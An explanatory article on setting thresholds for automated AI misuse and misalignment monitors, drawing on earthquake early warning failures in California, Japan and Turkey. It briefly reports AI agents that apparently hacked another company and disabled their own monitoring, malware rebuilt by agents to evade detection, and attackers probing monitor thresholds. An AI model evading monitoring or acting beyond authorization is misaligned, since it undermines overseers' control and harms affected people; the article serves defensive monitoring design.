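# Setting thresholds for automated alerts about AI incidents and misuse

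## What automated AI alerts are and why earthquake warning is a useful comparison

An automated alert is a message or action that a computer system triggers when its evidence of trouble passes a set level, called the threshold. Companies that run large AI models use these alerts to catch people who use a model for harmful purposes and AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, for instance by running commands on a computer) that do something nobody authorized. Staff cannot read every conversation or review everything agents do, so an automated system called a monitor scores this activity for signs of trouble. The threshold determines which cases lead to a response.

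A lower alert threshold means fewer missed events but more false alarms, so whoever sets it has to choose which mistake to make more often. Better evidence would reduce both, but it takes time to arrive, and an alert that comes after the damage is of little use.

Engineers who build earthquake warning systems have worked for decades on how to set alert thresholds. Mexico City has had a warning system since 1991, and Japan has issued public warnings since 2007, according to the United States Geological Survey (USGS). *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning*, a review of the field, describes a trade-off that AI alerts also face. High thresholds make alerts more accurate, while low ones add unnecessary alarms, and every alarm has some downside whether or not it was correct. The comparison is useful mainly because AI monitoring is much newer.

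### What AI monitors look for

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, names misuse and misalignment as the two things to guard against when outsiders use its models (*Managing frontier AI risk*). Misuse, the simpler idea, means that a person uses the model to do harm. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a range of cases, including a network of fake dating apps whose operators meant to defraud users.

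Misalignment means that a model behaves in ways the people responsible for it don't intend. A monitor typically detects it as an agent acting without authorization. In 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had, on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI called this the first known autonomous cyberattack by an AI.

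In both kinds of monitoring, a case gets a score, a score that crosses the threshold triggers an alert, and the alert leads to a response. The score can come from a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that check what users type for harmful requests and check Claude's answers before or after delivery. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the successive checks that OpenAI runs on agents inside the company: activation probes (small detectors that read signals from inside the model as it works), a reviewer that is itself an AI model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and finally people. A design like this has a threshold wherever one check passes a case to the next, so "the threshold" is often several numbers.

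The response depends on who or what set off the alert. When a user is the suspect, Anthropic's investigators review the activity, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They sometimes share what they learned with governments, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence*. When an AI agent is the suspect, the company can stop it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model it had trained for long-running tasks and was testing internally, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Stopping an agent can also slow the company's own work. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon noted that the company had taken down a popular system even though doing so slowed its internal progress, in a remark quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*.

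### How earthquake early warning works

In 1985 the seismologist Tom Heaton published what Caltech, Heaton's university, describes as the first paper on earthquake early warning. The method depends on differences in speed. The fastest waves from a rupturing fault, the P-waves, travel about 3.7 miles per second and generally do not shake the ground hard. The S-waves and surface waves, which do most of the damage, travel about 2.5 miles per second. Data networks carry signals many times faster than any of these waves.

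ShakeAlert, the system that USGS operates on the West Coast of the United States, exploits the gap in steps that USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning Overview* sets out:

1. Sensors near the source pick up the first P-waves and transmit the data to a processing center. The full network will have nearly 1,700 sensors.
2. Software estimates the earthquake's location, its magnitude and how hard the ground will shake in each place. This takes a matter of seconds.
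3. If the estimates pass the USGS thresholds, the system issues a message.
4. Licensed partners turn the message into alerts on phones or into automatic actions, such as slowing a train or closing a valve.

The partners apply their own thresholds. Phone apps can alert people who could feel at least weak shaking from an earthquake of magnitude 4.5 or above. Android phones use more urgent wording when the expected shaking is moderate or worse.

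The amount of warning people get depends mostly on their distance from the earthquake. In California, alerts typically go out five to eight seconds after the earthquake starts, according to Caltech. The damaging waves take 24 seconds to reach a town 60 miles away, so an alert that arrives six seconds after the start leaves 18 seconds to take cover or stop a train. Ten miles from the source, the waves arrive after four seconds, before an alert is ready. People that close, who usually get the worst shaking, are unlikely to have any warning.

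An earthquake early warning system detects an earthquake that has already started and warns places that the shaking has not yet reached. This differs from prediction, which would mean giving an earthquake's date, time, place and magnitude before it began. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning* (2019) stresses that nobody can do that. Most AI alerts also detect something that has already started. A fraudster has already typed a request, or an agent has already run a command, but it is unclear how much of the harm is still ahead.

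### Terms for right and wrong alerts

Each case a monitor scores is either real misuse or harmless, and it either sets off an alert or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 conversations and 100 of them are real misuse. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are realistic enough to show the difficulty.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
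| Real misuse | 80 correct alerts | 20 missed events | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 false alarms | 98,901 correct non-alerts | 99,900 |

The *base rate* is the share of monitored cases that are real events (100 of 100,000, or 0.1%). *Recall* is the share of real events that set off an alert (80 of 100, or 80%). The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that set off an alert (999 of 99,900, or 1%). *Precision* is the share of alerts that concern real events (80 of 1,079, or 7.4%).

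Many people find that last figure surprisingly low for a monitor that is wrong about only one harmless conversation in a hundred. It is low because of the base rate. Harmless conversations outnumber real misuse by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than correct ones. If the company raises the threshold until the false positive rate is 0.1% and recall drops to 50%, it gets about 150 alerts, a third of them correct, but misses 50 cases of misuse instead of 20.

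A *false alarm* is an alert when no real event took place. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) examines one from December 2025, when ShakeAlert sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that did not happen. A *precautionary alert* is an alert for a real event that turns out too weak to do harm where the alert is received. *How low should we alert?* (Saunders, Minson and Baltay, 2022) treats such alerts as a tradeoff for missing fewer dangerous events. If ShakeAlert warns only the places where it expects shaking at the target level, the warned area is too small, because real shaking varies from place to place. A lower threshold widens the area but also alerts people who will feel only mild shaking.

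Researchers do not all classify these alerts in the same way. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) calls an alert false whenever the shaking falls short of the user's threshold, so precautionary alerts count as false. Suppose 30 of the 80 correct alerts in the table concerned real but feeble attempts, such as a would-be fraudster who gave up after two messages. Precision is 7.4% if those 30 count as correct and 4.6% if they count as false. Anyone comparing two published error rates should first check which convention each one follows.

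The count of correct non-alerts is the largest number in the table and the least informative. Minson and colleagues point out that it is arbitrary, since adding more tiny and distant earthquakes to the catalog would inflate it without changing anything else. Likewise, an AI company that counts single messages instead of whole conversations, or includes millions of requests for recipes, will report a lower false positive rate from the same monitor. Precision and recall don't use this count, so adding easy cases does not improve them.

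The table leaves out *latency*, the time from the start of an event to the alert, or to the action that follows it. A monitor could flag the same 80 conversations a month late and its recall would be the same. A *missed event* here therefore means a harmful event for which the alert never came or came too late to use.

### What earthquakes and AI incidents have in common

AI incidents and damaging earthquakes are both rare among the cases a warning system has to sort. In March 2026, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported on the first five months of OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents. Out of tens of millions of agent sessions, about 1,000 had set off a moderate-severity alert, or at most one in ten thousand, and no real session had reached the highest level. Minson and colleagues simulated 10 million earthquakes across California, and only 0.051% were strong and close enough for the expected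 shaking at a given spot to reach 20% of the acceleration of gravity, roughly where moderate damage begins.

Rarity causes missed events as well as false alarms. Minson and colleagues gave their imaginary system perfect knowledge of every earthquake's size and position and had it send an alert whenever the expected shaking passed the damage level. Actual shaking still varies around the expected value by about a factor of two. Only a small fraction of the small or distant earthquakes shook much harder than expected, but such earthquakes were so common that this fraction outnumbered the big ones. Excluding correct non-alerts, 63% of the outcomes at the 20% level were missed events and only 25% were correct alerts. An AI monitor would have the same problem if many conversations scored just under its threshold and a few of those were dangerous. This depends on the monitor, so the company running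 it would have to check by sampling cases that set off no alert.

Evidence also grows as an event goes on. A big earthquake looks just like a small one in its first few seconds, and only continued rupture reveals the difference, according to the 2019 USGS article. Similarly, someone building a fake dating app probably starts with requests much like those of someone building a real one.

Waiting for that evidence uses up time when a warning could help. USGS gives the example of a magnitude 8 earthquake whose rupture begins far up the San Andreas fault and runs south to San Francisco. A resident of the city who chooses to be alerted only when expected shaking reaches the 20% level gets 8 seconds of warning. Someone who accepts alerts at 2%, which is too weak to cause damage, could get 48 seconds, but would also get many alerts for earthquakes that turn out to be harmless. Both figures assume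 that the alert system itself adds no delay. Delay can also be harmful in AI cases. Anthropic describes an intruder who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike earthquakes, people who misuse AI adapt to attempts to detect them. Saunders and colleagues could tune alert thresholds on 143 past earthquakes and reasonably expect the next one to behave like them. But Anthropic says that capable groups continuously test its safeguards and try to get around them. It also describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Those products belonged to other companies, but a group could test an AI company's monitor the same way. A threshold that worked on last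 year's cases may therefore fail on this year's, and publishing the exact figure could help people stay below it.

Instruments record whether an earthquake happened and how hard the ground shook, but deciding whether misuse happened often takes judgement. Probing a company's software for weaknesses can be a crime or a paid service, and one attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have extorted two companies and also collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to them. Similarly, many of the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in OpenAI's figures came from staff who were deliberately testing the system, and those could reasonably be counted as correct alerts or as false alarms. Precision and recall for an AI monitor therefore depend on judgements about which two careful reviewers may disagree.

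AI cases also run at very different speeds. An earthquake is over in seconds or minutes, so no scientist or emergency manager has time to approve an alert. Minson and colleagues note that this sets earthquake warning apart from warnings about other natural hazards. An AI agent can delete files just as fast, but one intruder in Anthropic's report used a stolen access key for about three weeks, and a fraud can go on for months. In the slow cases a company has time to gather more evidence and have a person review it, so the argument for alerting early on limited evidence applies only to the fast ones.

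The last difference is whom a mistake harms. An earthquake alert goes to the people in danger, and a false one usually gives them a brief scare and sends them under a table for a minute. A misuse alert tells the company about a particular person, and if the monitor is wrong, that person could have strangers read their private conversations, lose their account, or come to the attention of the police. Failing to act can be far worse, as the debate over OpenAI's handling of an account before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, showed. Pausing an AI agent by mistake wastes work but doesn't accuse anyone, so the earthquake engineers' preference for low thresholds transfers more easily to monitoring agents than to monitoring people.

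## What earthquake warning systems got wrong

Seismologists can usually work out why an earthquake warning went wrong, sometimes tracing the error to the faulty instrument. In most of the cases they have explained publicly, the system received bad data or wrongly estimated an earthquake's location or size. Only a few failures came from the alert threshold. An AI company should distinguish these causes when it reviews its own mistakes, because changing the threshold is the easiest response to a bad alert but often would not have prevented it.

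### Faulty signals

At 8:07 a.m. on December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake 14 miles east of Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. According to ShakeAlert's event summary (2025), the system predicted moderate shaking in Carson City and light shaking in Reno. The message also went out over Wireless Emergency Alerts, which US authorities use to send urgent messages to cellphones. Phones buzzed as far away as San Francisco, Graff reported in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025). ShakeAlert had sometimes alerted too many people before, but never without a real earthquake, its operations lead Robert de Groot said in KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. It had sent more than 170 real alerts since 2019.

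The correction took up to an hour, depending on where people looked. USGS staff, who are on watch around the clock, checked the data and removed the event from the agency's web pages within moments, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). The alert was cancelled about an hour after it was sent, according to FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen*.

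ShakeAlert has a rule that should stop this kind of error. Its chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, told FOX 5 DC that an alert requires data from at least four sensors, spaced about 20 kilometers apart. On December 4 the system had data from five. USGS found that three of them gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the data processing centers. A fourth had a broken seismometer, and a fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. The software's safeguards failed to discard the bad data.

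Requiring several stations to agree works well when their errors are independent. Suppose each station wrongly reports a seismic wave in one of every 1,000 ten-second periods (an invented figure). If the errors are independent, four given stations will all be wrong in the same period about once in 300,000 years. Now suppose three of the four share a communications link, and a fault in the link makes all three wrongly report a wave in one of every 100,000 periods. All four will then be wrong together about once in 32 years, because only the fourth station's error has to coincide with the fault. A large network contains many such groups, so four false reports will coincide sooner somewhere in the network.

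The same reasoning applies to an AI company that waits for two monitors to agree before it sends an alert. If both were trained on the same mislabeled conversations, or both use the same incomplete log of an agent's actions, the second adds much less protection than it appears to.

After the false alert, operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations, and in January 2026 USGS was working on changes to how the software recognizes false triggers. A real magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in December 2024 had already drawn attention to the handling of spurious triggers, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). One night in March 2026, USGS's automatic detection system reported several earthquakes in Northern California that had not happened, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8, according to SFist's *Another Technical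 Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). No phones sounded an alarm, and the reported magnitudes were in any case below the phone apps' minimum of 4.5.

The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) issues two kinds of earthquake alert. *Forecasts* go to railways, businesses and app makers, and can be based on data from one station. *Warnings* go to the general public when the agency expects shaking of at least "lower 5" on a Japanese scale that runs from 0 to 7. On the afternoon of August 1, 2016, a single station at Futtsu, on Tokyo Bay, reported enormous motion, and the system issued a forecast of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake with shaking of 7, the maximum.

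No public warning followed, because a warning requires at least two stations to detect shaking, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *平成28年8月1日17時09分頃に発表した緊急地震速報（予報）について* (2016). When no other station reported shaking, the agency cancelled the forecast after 15 seconds. But the two-station rule applied only to the agency's public warnings. According to Rappler, users of the Yurekuru app received the magnitude 9.1 message, and the cancellation did not reach some app operators in time. More than 40% of people in the Tokyo area already received forecasts, most often through apps, according to a survey in the agency's *緊急地震速報（予報）の利活用の進展と課題* (2016). The false forecasts also disrupted some trains.

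Three minutes later the same station set off a second false forecast, which the agency never cancelled. The station's data had a timestamp three minutes old. The system stops processing an event after three minutes, so it closed this one immediately, before it could send a correction.

The cause was a failed power unit. The Japan Meteorological Agency suspected lightning but could not confirm it. It temporarily stopped using all 15 stations that had the same weakness, so the system might detect a shallow earthquake near one of them up to four seconds later, according to its *平成28年8月1日に発表した緊急地震速報（予報）の原因等について* (2016). That is a substantial delay when a typical warning gives only seconds of notice.

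The permanent fix was to reject readings that make no physical sense. The Futtsu station had reported that the ground moved about 10 meters, while the largest earthquakes on record had never produced a reading above one meter. The agency also planned to cap the magnitude that the system can infer from one station. It used a formula that relates an earthquake's magnitude *M* to the number of seconds *T* for which the fault keeps rupturing:

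log₁₀ *T* = 0.5*M* − 2.3

By this formula, a magnitude 9.1 earthquake takes about 180 seconds to develop, but the system had estimated that magnitude after three or four seconds. In more than 99% of cases, a second station detects an earthquake within 15 seconds of the first. Fifteen seconds of rupture corresponds to roughly magnitude 7, so the system can ignore any higher estimate while only one station reports shaking.

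A rule that requires two stations helps confirm that an earthquake is real, but it doesn't check the earthquake's size. On August 25, 2009, a magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck off Chiba, near Tokyo, and nobody felt it. One of the four stations that contributed data sent abnormally large readings, which inflated the estimated magnitude. The Japan Meteorological Agency warned central Tokyo and all or part of four neighboring prefectures, according to its *緊急地震速報（警報）の誤報について* (2009). It apologized that morning and stopped using the station. In August 2013, another false warning, for a magnitude 7.8 earthquake, reached phones across much of the country. The agency blamed electronic noise, according to Digital Trends.

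### Merged and misplaced earthquakes

The Japan Meteorological Agency issued 17 public earthquake warnings in the 41 months before the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of March 11, 2011, and 96 in the ten months after it, according to Kikuta, Hirano and colleagues in *Earthquake Early Warning of JMA*. They count 27 of those 96 as false alarms, meaning that shaking did not exceed intensity 3 anywhere. There were so many aftershocks that the system combined signals from earthquakes that struck at the same time in different places, and so got their locations and magnitudes wrong.

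*How to improve earthquake early warning for multiple simultaneous earthquakes* reports a much higher count of more than 40 false alarms in the first two months, presumably because it uses a broader definition. A monthly tally from the Japan Meteorological Agency shows 71 warnings in March and April 2011, so on the higher count more than half were false. On either count, the system had worked tolerably in normal times but became much less reliable in the weeks when people most needed it. An AI monitor that a company has tested only on ordinary traffic could likewise do badly during a large coordinated attack.

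In December 2016 the agency introduced a new method for telling simultaneous earthquakes apart. It compares many possible locations against both the timing and the strength of the signals. The first inappropriate warning under the new method came on January 5, 2018. A magnitude 4.0 earthquake struck Toyama, on Japan's west coast, and about three seconds later a magnitude 4.5 struck some 400 kilometers away, off Ibaraki on the east coast. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報評価・改善検討会 技術部会（第8回） 資料* (2018) reconstructs what the software did:

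1. The new method correctly identified two earthquakes.
2. A follow-up check found that 66.7% of the relevant station reports could belong to either one. The limit was 50%, so the software treated them as a single earthquake and deleted the one off Ibaraki.
3. An older method then found the Ibaraki earthquake again. Because it was less than 500 kilometers from the earthquake already on file, the software recorded it as an update and not as a new event.
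4. The update moved the earthquake's location to Ibaraki but kept the readings from two stations near Toyama. Only a much larger earthquake off Ibaraki could have shaken Toyama that hard, so the estimate rose to magnitude 6.4.

The warning went out to 15 regions 19.4 seconds after the first detection. Millions of people in and around Tokyo received it, according to The Citizen's *Two minor quakes ‘wrongly trigger’ Japan’s alert system*. Shaking reached intensity 3 in one region and stayed at 2 or below in the other 14. The software never fully corrected its magnitude estimate, which was still 5.9 in its last report, 75 seconds after detection. Yet this warning would not count as false in the agency's own table, which uses the word only for cases where no region exceeds intensity 2.

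To fix this, the agency planned to introduce a check in March 2018 that compares the estimated magnitude with the shaking recorded by stations near the supposed source. When engineers reran the January data, the check rejected the inflated estimates. The agency was more cautious about changing the 50% limit, which it had tested on many of the 2011 failures. A stricter rule for merging earthquakes would separate more small ones correctly, but it might split one huge earthquake into several smaller ones and so underestimate the danger.

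AI companies face a similar choice when they group suspicious activity into cases. Merging two strangers who share a network may make an innocent person look like part of a serious attack. But if the company fails to connect five accounts that one attacker controls, each account may stay below the threshold.

A location error can also inflate the estimated magnitude of a single earthquake. Shaking weakens with distance, so the software adjusts each reading for the estimated distance to the earthquake. On July 30, 2020, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck near Torishima, a remote Pacific island. The system placed it much closer to Tokyo, then calculated a magnitude of 7.3 using a reading from a station more than 800 kilometers from that false location. The Japan Meteorological Agency warned Tokyo and 14 other prefectures, but nobody there felt anything. In response, the agency planned to exclude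 stations more than 700 kilometers from the estimated source starting that September, according to its *緊急地震速報の緊急的な改善策の実施について* (2020).

Much smaller location errors can matter too. On October 4, 2018, the system placed a magnitude 4.6 earthquake about 50 kilometers too far out to sea and estimated its magnitude at 6.7. The warning covered Tokyo and five other prefectures, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *平成30年10月4日00時15分に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2018). Shaking reached intensity 4 in two of the six prefectures and only 1 in the others.

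Companies that pass alerts on can make these errors worse. On October 20, 2016, noise at one station combined with a real magnitude 5.3 earthquake, and the system briefly estimated a magnitude of 7.2 at a depth of 360 kilometers. JMA did not predict any shaking, because it makes no predictions for earthquakes deeper than 150 kilometers, where it can't make them accurately. But some private providers used the false location and magnitude to calculate the shaking themselves and sent the results to their customers. Similarly, if an AI company shares raw monitor scores with other companies, they could send alerts that its own threshold would have blocked.

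Many of these were precautionary alerts rather than false alarms, since a real earthquake had occurred. But the extra warnings resulted from mistakes rather than a deliberately low threshold, and they gave nobody more time to respond.

### Earthquakes that looked too small

Warning systems can also underestimate a disaster, as Japan's did in the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. The Japan Meteorological Agency warned the Tohoku district before strong shaking hit its cities. However, the fault kept rupturing for minutes, and the agency's real-time estimate never rose much above magnitude 8. The earthquake was magnitude 9.0, which releases more than 20 times as much energy as magnitude 8.1. The public warning did not extend to Tokyo, where shaking passed the level that should have triggered one. The agency still lists the limited accuracy of magnitude estimates, "especially for large earthquakes", among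 the system's limitations.

One of the agency's responses was PLUM (Propagation of Local Undamped Motion), a method that doesn't require an estimate of magnitude. It uses the shaking already recorded by stations within 30 kilometers of a place to predict similar shaking there, after adjusting for soil. It can therefore follow a huge rupture as it spreads, but because it uses only nearby stations, it usually gives less warning than a good early estimate of the earthquake's location and size. The agency decided to run both methods, issue an alert when either prediction first crosses the threshold, and update the alert with the higher prediction.

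PLUM sometimes overestimates shaking. The agency tested it on 101 shallow earthquakes from 2008 to 2016, all of which had produced shaking of at least lower 5. In ten of them, it overestimated the shaking somewhere by two or more points on the scale. All ten were smaller than magnitude 6 and less than 10 kilometers deep, and the overestimates affected only one to three regions next to the epicenter. The agency accepted these errors to miss fewer dangerous earthquakes.

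An AI company can similarly send alerts for damage an agent has already done, such as deleting files without permission, as well as for signs of what the agent might do next. Alerts about damage come later, but they don't depend on correctly predicting what the agent will do.

Google's Android system, which detects earthquakes using motion sensors in people's phones, made a far larger error on February 6, 2023. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southeastern Turkey, the system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1546* (2026), which collects news reports on the failure. The most urgent warning reached 469 people, and about 500,000 received a less urgent notice. The two earthquakes that struck the region that day killed more than 55,000 people.

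A BBC investigation reported in 2023 that the alerts had failed to reach many residents, but Google did not publicly acknowledge the problem until 2025. By then, its researchers had revised the algorithm and rerun it on data from the earthquake. They found that about 10 million people could have received the urgent warning, with up to 35 seconds to reach safety. This suggests that the phones had gathered enough data and the software had processed it incorrectly. But a rerun is an easier test than a live earthquake, because the engineers already knew the right answer.

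New earthquakes offer a better test, although there is little evidence so far. In June 2026 the Android system alerted people in Venezuela seconds before two powerful earthquakes, according to news reports collected in the OECD's *Google's Android AI System Issues Early Earthquake Alerts in Venezuela* (2026). The reports differ on whether thousands or millions of people received an alert. They also don't show how many people received the right level of alert, and the alert level is what the system got wrong in Turkey.

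Not every miss involves such a large error. JMA issued nine public warnings between February 2017 and January 2018, and shaking reached lower 5 somewhere in only four of those nine earthquakes. During the same period, four other earthquakes reached that level without a warning. On the scale's finer instrument readings, lower 5 begins at 4.5:

| Earthquake without a warning | Highest predicted shaking | Highest measured shaking |
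|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2017, off Fukushima | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| June 20, 2017, Bungo Channel | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| July 1, 2017, Iburi | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| July 2, 2017, Aso | 3.8 | 4.7 |

A small underestimate can also delay a warning. During a magnitude 5.4 earthquake in Nagano on June 30, 2011, the predicted shaking stayed at 4.4 while the magnitude estimate slowly grew. The warning went out about 52 seconds after the earthquake began, when the prediction reached the threshold of 4.5. The agency calculated that PLUM would have crossed that threshold after about 11 seconds, not counting delays in receiving the data.

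### Thresholds above what people wanted

In July 2019, earthquakes of magnitude 6.4 and 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in the California desert north of Los Angeles. ShakeAlert detected both. Los Angeles had recently launched its own alert app, which notified people only of earthquakes of at least magnitude 5.0 that were likely to cause light shaking or worse in Los Angeles County. The expected shaking there fell just short of that level, so the app sent no alerts. Many residents felt the ground move and wondered why they hadn't received one. Officials then lowered the thresholds to magnitude 4.5 and weak shaking.

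A magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County on June 24, 2026, showed the drawback of a low alert threshold. Well over a million people in Northern California probably received an alert, including many in the San Francisco Bay Area, where most people felt nothing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026). The system did not malfunction. De Groot said the low threshold gives people closer to the epicenter more time to react.

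### Which failures a different threshold would have prevented

A different threshold could have prevented some of these failures, but often at a high price:

| Failure | Threshold change that would have prevented it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2025 | Raise the minimum magnitude from 4.5 to 6 | No alert for real earthquakes such as the 5.6 in Mendocino County |
| Tokyo Bay forecast, 2016 | None, since the forecast was already at the top of the scale | Not applicable |
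| Ibaraki, 2018 | Raise the warning level from lower 5 to lower 6 | No warning for any earthquake that year that truly reached lower 5 after a warning, since none exceeded upper 5 |
| Turkey, 2023 | Send the urgent warning for earthquakes estimated at only 4.5 to 4.9 | Urgent warnings for many minor earthquakes |
| Four missed earthquakes in Japan, 2017 | Lower the warning level from 4.5 to 4.0 to catch three, or to 3.8 to catch all four | More warnings for weak shaking |
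| Los Angeles, 2019 | Lower it from light to weak shaking, as officials did | More alerts for people who feel nothing |

Los Angeles is the clearest case for changing the threshold, because the system's estimates were good enough and people wanted alerts for weaker shaking. It is less certain that a lower threshold would have helped with the four Japanese misses. The predictions in the agency's table come from the final forecast for each earthquake, so some warnings might have come only after the strong shaking had arrived.

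Fixing the failures in Nevada, Tokyo Bay, Ibaraki and Turkey required data checks and better estimates, not a different threshold. The estimates were so far off that any threshold able to compensate for them would have made the system much worse at handling ordinary earthquakes.

An AI company can test for this difference by correcting the inputs to a failed case and scoring it again. For example, if a monitor flagged a user because it had merged two people's accounts, the company should separate the accounts and see whether the score drops below the threshold. If it does, the company should fix how it links accounts. If the score stays high and reviewers still find the user harmless, the scoring or the threshold is at fault, and one case is rarely enough to tell which.

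## Deciding what should trigger an alert and what it should do

A rule such as "alert when the score passes 0.8" is incomplete. Nobody can tell whether 0.8 is too high or too low without knowing what event the alert is for, what evidence the score is based on, who receives the alert, and what they or the system will do in response.

If a fraud monitor flags any user who asks how scams work, most of the people it flags will be students, journalists and worried relatives. Far fewer cases qualify if it flags only users who are defrauding someone now. A score based on one message is also weaker evidence than the same score based on a month of account activity. A doubtful alert is useful to an investigator who can look up the account's history, but not to a program that bans accounts automatically.

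ShakeAlert's designers had to settle all four points. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) defines the event as strong shaking, level 6 or higher on the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale. The evidence is the estimated magnitude and the shaking predicted for each place. The recipients are people and machines in the affected area. People are supposed to drop, cover and hold on, which takes 5 to 15 seconds, so an alert that arrives three seconds before strong shaking gives them too little time.

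The threshold for sending an alert can be lower than the threshold for the event it warns about. Phones sound an earthquake alert when the predicted shaking reaches MMI 3 or 4, although the danger starts at 6. Saunders and colleagues call the lower figure the alert threshold and the higher one the target threshold. An AI company can likewise alert on a 20% chance that an agent is stealing data, even though only actual theft counts as the event.

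### Actions from mild to severe

The possible responses to an AI alert differ greatly in what they cost when the alert is wrong:

| Action | Cost if the alert is wrong | Suitable threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Log the case | Storage and some loss of privacy | Very low |
| Refuse a reply | An honest user has to rephrase or look elsewhere | Low |
| Page staff | Staff time, and less attention for other alerts | Low to medium |
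| Pause an AI agent | Lost or delayed work | Low if the agent could do fast, permanent damage, otherwise medium |
| Suspend an account | A customer loses access, perhaps to something their job depends on | High |
| Notify a regulator | Staff time and possible publicity | Set mainly by law |
| Warn the public | Needless worry, and perhaps less trust in the next warning | High, unless people must act within minutes to protect themselves |

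A single threshold won't work for all of these. In the first section's invented example, only 80 of 1,079 alerts were correct. That is accurate enough for a log, but a company that suspended every flagged account would suspend up to 999 innocent users. With the stricter threshold, it would still suspend about 100 innocent users, and its log would omit half of the real cases.

Some cases call for taking the actions in the table in a different order. For example, an agent that is deleting a database should be paused before anyone has read the alert. A company may want a default-pause rule, which stops the activity unless a person shows in time that the alert is a false alarm. Reports to the police need a separate threshold because they can do lasting harm to the person reported.

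Logging should have the lowest threshold, partly because a company can't log an event after the fact. If the company wrongly decides not to page anyone, it can still find the case later, but only if it kept a record.

### How earthquake systems divide their alerts

USGS and the emergency agencies of California, Oregon and Washington set minimum levels for each way of delivering an earthquake alert, and the companies that deliver the alerts can choose stricter levels. McGuire and colleagues give the levels for phone apps such as MyShake and for Wireless Emergency Alerts. Google's *Android early earthquake warnings* describes three alert levels on Android phones, up from the two that McGuire and colleagues describe.

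| Alert | Minimum magnitude | Predicted shaking | How it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyShake app | 4.5 | MMI 3 (weak) or more | App notification |
| Wireless Emergency Alert | 5.0 | MMI 4 (light) or more | Distinctive sound and vibration |
| Android "Be Aware" | 4.5 | MMI 3 or 4 | Obeys volume and Do Not Disturb settings |
| Android "Be Ready" | A "significant" earthquake | MMI 4 | May override Do Not Disturb |
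| Android "Take Action" | 4.5 | MMI 5 (moderate) or more | Overrides Do Not Disturb, turns on the screen and plays a loud sound |

A magnitude 4.7 earthquake can therefore trigger a MyShake alert on one person's phone while a neighbor without the app gets none. ShakeAlert's *Alert Delivery Thresholds* warns users to expect this.

The levels for Wireless Emergency Alerts are higher because the messages must meet the federal government's criteria for an "imminent threat". Higher levels also make practical sense because phone owners are enrolled automatically, according to the State of California's *Wireless Emergency Alerts*. People who install MyShake have asked to hear about earthquakes, so they probably put up with more alerts for weak shaking.

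Android's earthquake alert levels differ in how much they interrupt people as well as in the information they give. An AI company could do the same for its own staff by leaving weak alerts on a dashboard, sending stronger ones to the team during working hours, and waking someone up for the strongest. But more tiers also create more chances to send an alert at the wrong level, as when Android sent mostly its less urgent notice in the 2023 Turkey earthquake.

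McGuire and colleagues also tested raising these thresholds. In reruns of past earthquakes, the minimum magnitude could rise to about 5.5 without hurting performance in large earthquakes, but raising the threshold for predicted shaking from MMI 4 to MMI 5 cut warning times sharply. An AI company whose alert depends on both the likely severity of an incident and the monitor's confidence should likewise test each threshold separately, because raising one may do more harm than raising the other.

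### How the definition of an incident moves the threshold

Suppose a monitor for AI agents sends 500 alerts in a month. In 200 of these cases, an agent actually tried to reach a system it had no permission to use. In 10, it read non-public data, and nobody was hurt in any of them. The monitor's precision is 40%, 2% or zero, depending on whether an incident means an attempt, a reading of non-public data, or harm to a person. A company that used the narrowest definition would conclude from the same alerts that its threshold was far too low.

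Legal definitions tend to be narrow. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a model materially contributing, through certain kinds of conduct, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage.
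3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

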